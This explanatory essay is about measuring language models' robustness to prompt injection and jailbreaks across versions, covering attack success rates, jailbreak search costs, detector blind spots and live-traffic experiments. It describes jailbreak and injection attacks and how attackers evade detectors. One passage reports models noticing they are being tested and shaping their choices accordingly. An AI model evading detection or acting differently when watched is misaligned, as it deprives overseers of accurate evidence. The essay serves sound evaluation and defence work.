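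The card supports the conclusion that the complete system resisted this attacker better than its predecessor did. It doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted everything, because the filter may have removed the most dangerous requests and left the model with the easier ones. A test of Fable 5.1 with the filter off would show how much the model contributed.

The filter, meant to guard against a different kind of misuse, may have made prompt injection easier by replacing Fable 5 with a less robust model, Opus 4.8. In July, the older Shade succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards. Opus 4.8's rate that month was 7.0%. In September, Shade succeeded on 9.7% of attempts against Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests that got a valid response.

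### The same model in two reports

Anthropic tested Opus 5 for both the July and the September card, and its published rates changed a great deal although it was not a new version:

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September | Known changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with reasoning | 0.56% | 2.68% | Filters switched on |
| Computer use, without reasoning | 0.39% | 3.57% | A wrong setting corrected, filters switched on |
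| Attacks from public competitions, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks, filters switched on |
| Browser use, with reasoning | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 environments instead of 129, filters switched on |

The wrong setting in the second row let the newer models reason in runs labelled "without thinking". The July card therefore reported a fall from 6.21% on Opus 4.8 to 0.39% on Opus 5, a sixteenfold improvement. With the corrected September figure, the improvement is less than twofold.

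Comparing across cards would also give a poor estimate of Fable 5.1's progress on the competition attacks. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% in September, half of Opus 5's rate in July. But when both models were tested on the September edition, Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's.

Results across more versions are even harder to interpret. On the computer-use test, Shade reached 0% of its goals within 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 with reasoning. That rate rose to 78.6% for the next model, Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat, then fell to 50% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for Opus 5. Opus 4.6 may have been much less robust than Opus 4.5, but a stronger attacker is another likely explanation for the rise, because Anthropic had responded to the 0% result by promising to develop stronger attacks.

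Comparisons between versions sometimes end because a benchmark is replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would have achieved 99% of them instead of 63%, so some goals must have been much harder than others. Anthropic later retired this benchmark because several releases had scored too well for it to distinguish them. Results on its replacement are given for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so later models have no comparable figure for 100.

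Gray Swan's newer benchmark also shows the selection problem with saved attacks. Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets. The internal browser test has no such exclusion. Its attacks came from testing Opus 4.7, which may make Opus 4.7 and its closest relatives look weaker than later models.

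### Separating a model from its safeguards

One set of published figures does allow a rough split. In 2025, Anthropic tested its browser assistant using several models, each with the old safeguards and with improved ones that included a new system prompt and a detection classifier. An attacker got 100 attempts in each environment. These are the success rates for two of the models:

| | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
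|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Attack success falls by 9.4 points from the top left cell to the bottom right. Depending on which change comes first, the safeguards account for 6.2 to 8.9 of those points and the model for 0.5 to 3.2. The safeguards contributed most of the fall in either order, provided the attacker could adapt to the improved safeguards as well as it could to the old ones. The figures don't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the classifier.

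Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each attack in this test succeeded. Anthropic says this judge can produce false alarms but misses almost no successful attacks. False alarms could make up a larger share of the 1.4% than of the 10.8%. The 2026 browser tests use a program that checks whether the injected instruction took effect.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on another company's benchmark

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as an earlier model, but Gray Swan's competition attacks succeeded almost as often on Sol as on GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic's July card, they succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Sol and 20.8% on GPT-5.5.

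Both results can be correct. OpenAI trained Sol on attacks from its own automated attacker and tested it on a different benchmark. The older model it compared Sol with may not have been GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a competitor, published the other figures, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public service may have changed between the tests. Still, the results on the competition attacks show no sign of a general sixfold improvement in resistance to prompt injection. Progress from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 was similarly uneven across attacks.

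### Time to a successful attack

When attackers eventually break every version, evaluators can still compare how long the first success takes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many harmful requests, for biological misuse. They found one for each model, but it took about 10 minutes of expert work on the earlier model and more than 7 hours, around 40 times as long, on the later one.

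A single search is also subject to luck. Suppose that two versions are equally robust and that a search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + r)

A threefold increase in search time would happen by chance one time in four, and a 42-fold increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, one time in 43. The Institute's result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a doubling based on one search per version would be weak evidence of improvement.

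Leaving failed searches out of the median time to a successful attack makes a model version look easier to attack. If three teams succeed after 2, 5 and 9 hours and two others give up after 20, the median is 9 hours across all five teams but 5 hours across only the three that succeeded.

Evaluators also become more skilled between releases. If a team takes 10 hours to break each of two versions but has learned to work twice as fast in between, the new version is twice as hard to break. Retesting the old version doesn't fully solve this, because the team may remember what worked. Randomly assigning new testers to the two versions would give a fairer comparison. Breaking a version can also take longer for reasons unrelated to skill or robustness, such as slower answers or account bans, although bans are part of the defence if the claim is about the whole service.

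### The cost of a jailbreak

In their AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues measure the outcome in money. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining published techniques at random, and an experienced attacker designed another 500. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
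|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No success |

The expert's jailbreaks were 12 times as likely to be universal as random ones on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. An evaluator who switched from random search to an expert between two model versions could mistake this difference for a loss of robustness.

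Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak should expect to pay. In simplified form,

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The attacker saves money by testing each candidate jailbreak on a few requests and fully testing only the promising candidates. The estimate also counts near-copies of a jailbreak as partly the same discovery. For Grok 4.5, the estimate is $102 to $206 in the four domains where the search succeeded.

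Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives $14,200 as a lower limit on the cost of finding one. This is a statistical limit for attackers who draw on the same collection of techniques, and someone with a better method might pay much less. The search found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also found none in Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. All four have the same limit, so the leaderboard can't show whether the newer models improved on the older ones.

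Another drawback of cost as a measure of robustness is that it depends on the developer's prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous versions, which made the same number of attempts cheaper for attackers too. The lower price affects the real risk, but not the model's resistance to each attempt. Evaluators who want to isolate resistance should report the number of attempts as well as the cost.

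On the leaderboard, the expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher on the new version. The expert had not optimised the set for either version. This suggests a change specific to biology, such as a new filter, more than greater caution in general. But the ten jailbreaks may share techniques, so blocking one technique could have stopped several.

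Judge errors also affect these counts. In a human check of 600 answers, the leaderboard's automated judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If those rates applied to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%. The judge missed similar shares of successes on Grok 4.3 and Gemini. The sample contained no successes against Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it provides no estimate of the judge's miss rate on the more robust models.

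### Attacked and plain requests

In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues gave eight open models harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that they call the resilience gap. The figures compare two kinds of prompt on the same models, so they don't show whether any model improved on its predecessor.

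Developers could calculate the gap for successive versions. Subtracting the plain rate would remove false alarms that are equally common in both conditions, which is useful because the benchmark's judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. But the gap can also shrink when a new version is less safe. If unsafe answers to plain requests rise from 5% to 15% while the rate under attack stays at 20%, the gap falls from 15 points to 5.

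The gap also varied widely between models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the overall average implies a gap of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or because they failed to understand the requests.

### Testing safeguards on live traffic

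Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits covered general behaviour, not just attacks, and Anthropic didn't measure how much the awareness changed the results. Evidence from real use partly avoids this problem.

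Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, which is called a staged rollout. If they choose those users at random, the rollout is an experiment in which both versions face the same mix of attackers in the same weeks. A company can also randomise which users get a single filter, or keep a small group on the old system for longer, which is called a holdback.

Attacks can spread between the groups in these experiments. One person may have accounts in both, and people share prompts, so an attack discovered on the weaker version is soon tried on the stronger one. Randomising by organisation or region instead of by account reduces this spillover but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

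Successful attacks may also be very rare. If they occur in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and a mitigation halves that rate, a trial needs nearly 5 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Withholding a filter from that many conversations may be unacceptable when the possible harm is severe. The company could instead compare the current filter with a stricter one, so nobody gets less protection than before.

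Another option is a shadow test, which *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as running a new model on the same live inputs as the current one while users see only the current model's answers. This gives paired results. However, an attacker in a long conversation responds to the answers they see, so the new model receives attacks adapted to the current one, as in a frozen attack set. A shadow test works better for single messages, or for checking how often a new filter would block ordinary users.

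### Why logged attacks can decrease

Most companies already have logs, and comparing them before and after a change is cheap. But logs contain only the successes that a detector or a reviewer noticed:

logged successes = attempts × success rate × share of successes detected

In this invented example, a company logs 400 successful attacks in the month before a change and 160 in the month after:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Share detected | Real successes | Logged successes |
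|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 |
| After: the mitigation works | 10,000 | 2% | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| After: attackers leave | 4,000 | 5% | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| After: attackers hide better | 10,000 | 5% | 32% | 500 | 160 |
| After: attackers change method | 10,000 | 8% | 20% | 800 | 160 |

In the last row, real successes rise by 60% while the logged number falls by 60%. This could happen if most attackers switched to a more effective method that the detector didn't recognise.

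Dividing logged successes by attempts adjusts for a fall in the number of attackers, but not for a change in who they are. Suppose beginners make 9,000 attempts and succeed on 1%, while experts make 1,000 and succeed on 41%. The overall success rate is 5%. If the experts move to a competitor's model, the rate falls to 1% even though security hasn't improved. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers may look for a weaker model, so a real mitigation at one company can also move harm elsewhere.

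Research on real attackers suggests that their methods change. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Sharing increasingly moved from online communities to websites that collect prompts, and some users kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, though one highly effective prompt had been online for over 240 days.

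*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet and colleagues, 2025) used ten months of real conversations to study how well detectors work as jailbreaks change. A detector trained once did worse on later jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own labels lowered the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations.

Retraining the detector complicates before-and-after comparisons, though, because a better detector finds more attacks and can make a successful mitigation look like a failure. The company should run the new detector on the old logs as well. That corrects for the change of detector, but not for new attacks that the new detector still misses.

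After a researcher reported problems with Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got past them to obtain genuinely dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek. This is limited evidence that no attack succeeded, because the review would have missed any success it couldn't recognise.

Failed attacks in a public challenge are also limited evidence. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email assistant based on Opus 4.6 reveal a secret, and points out that this does not guarantee that future attempts will fail. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.05%.

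Companies can learn more from logs by having people review a random sample of conversations that the detector did not flag, both before and after the change. They can also use difference-in-differences if parallel trends are plausible. When a mitigation blocks a known method, the company should check whether the same accounts have stopped attacking or moved to another method, though it can't follow people who open new accounts or switch to another company's model.
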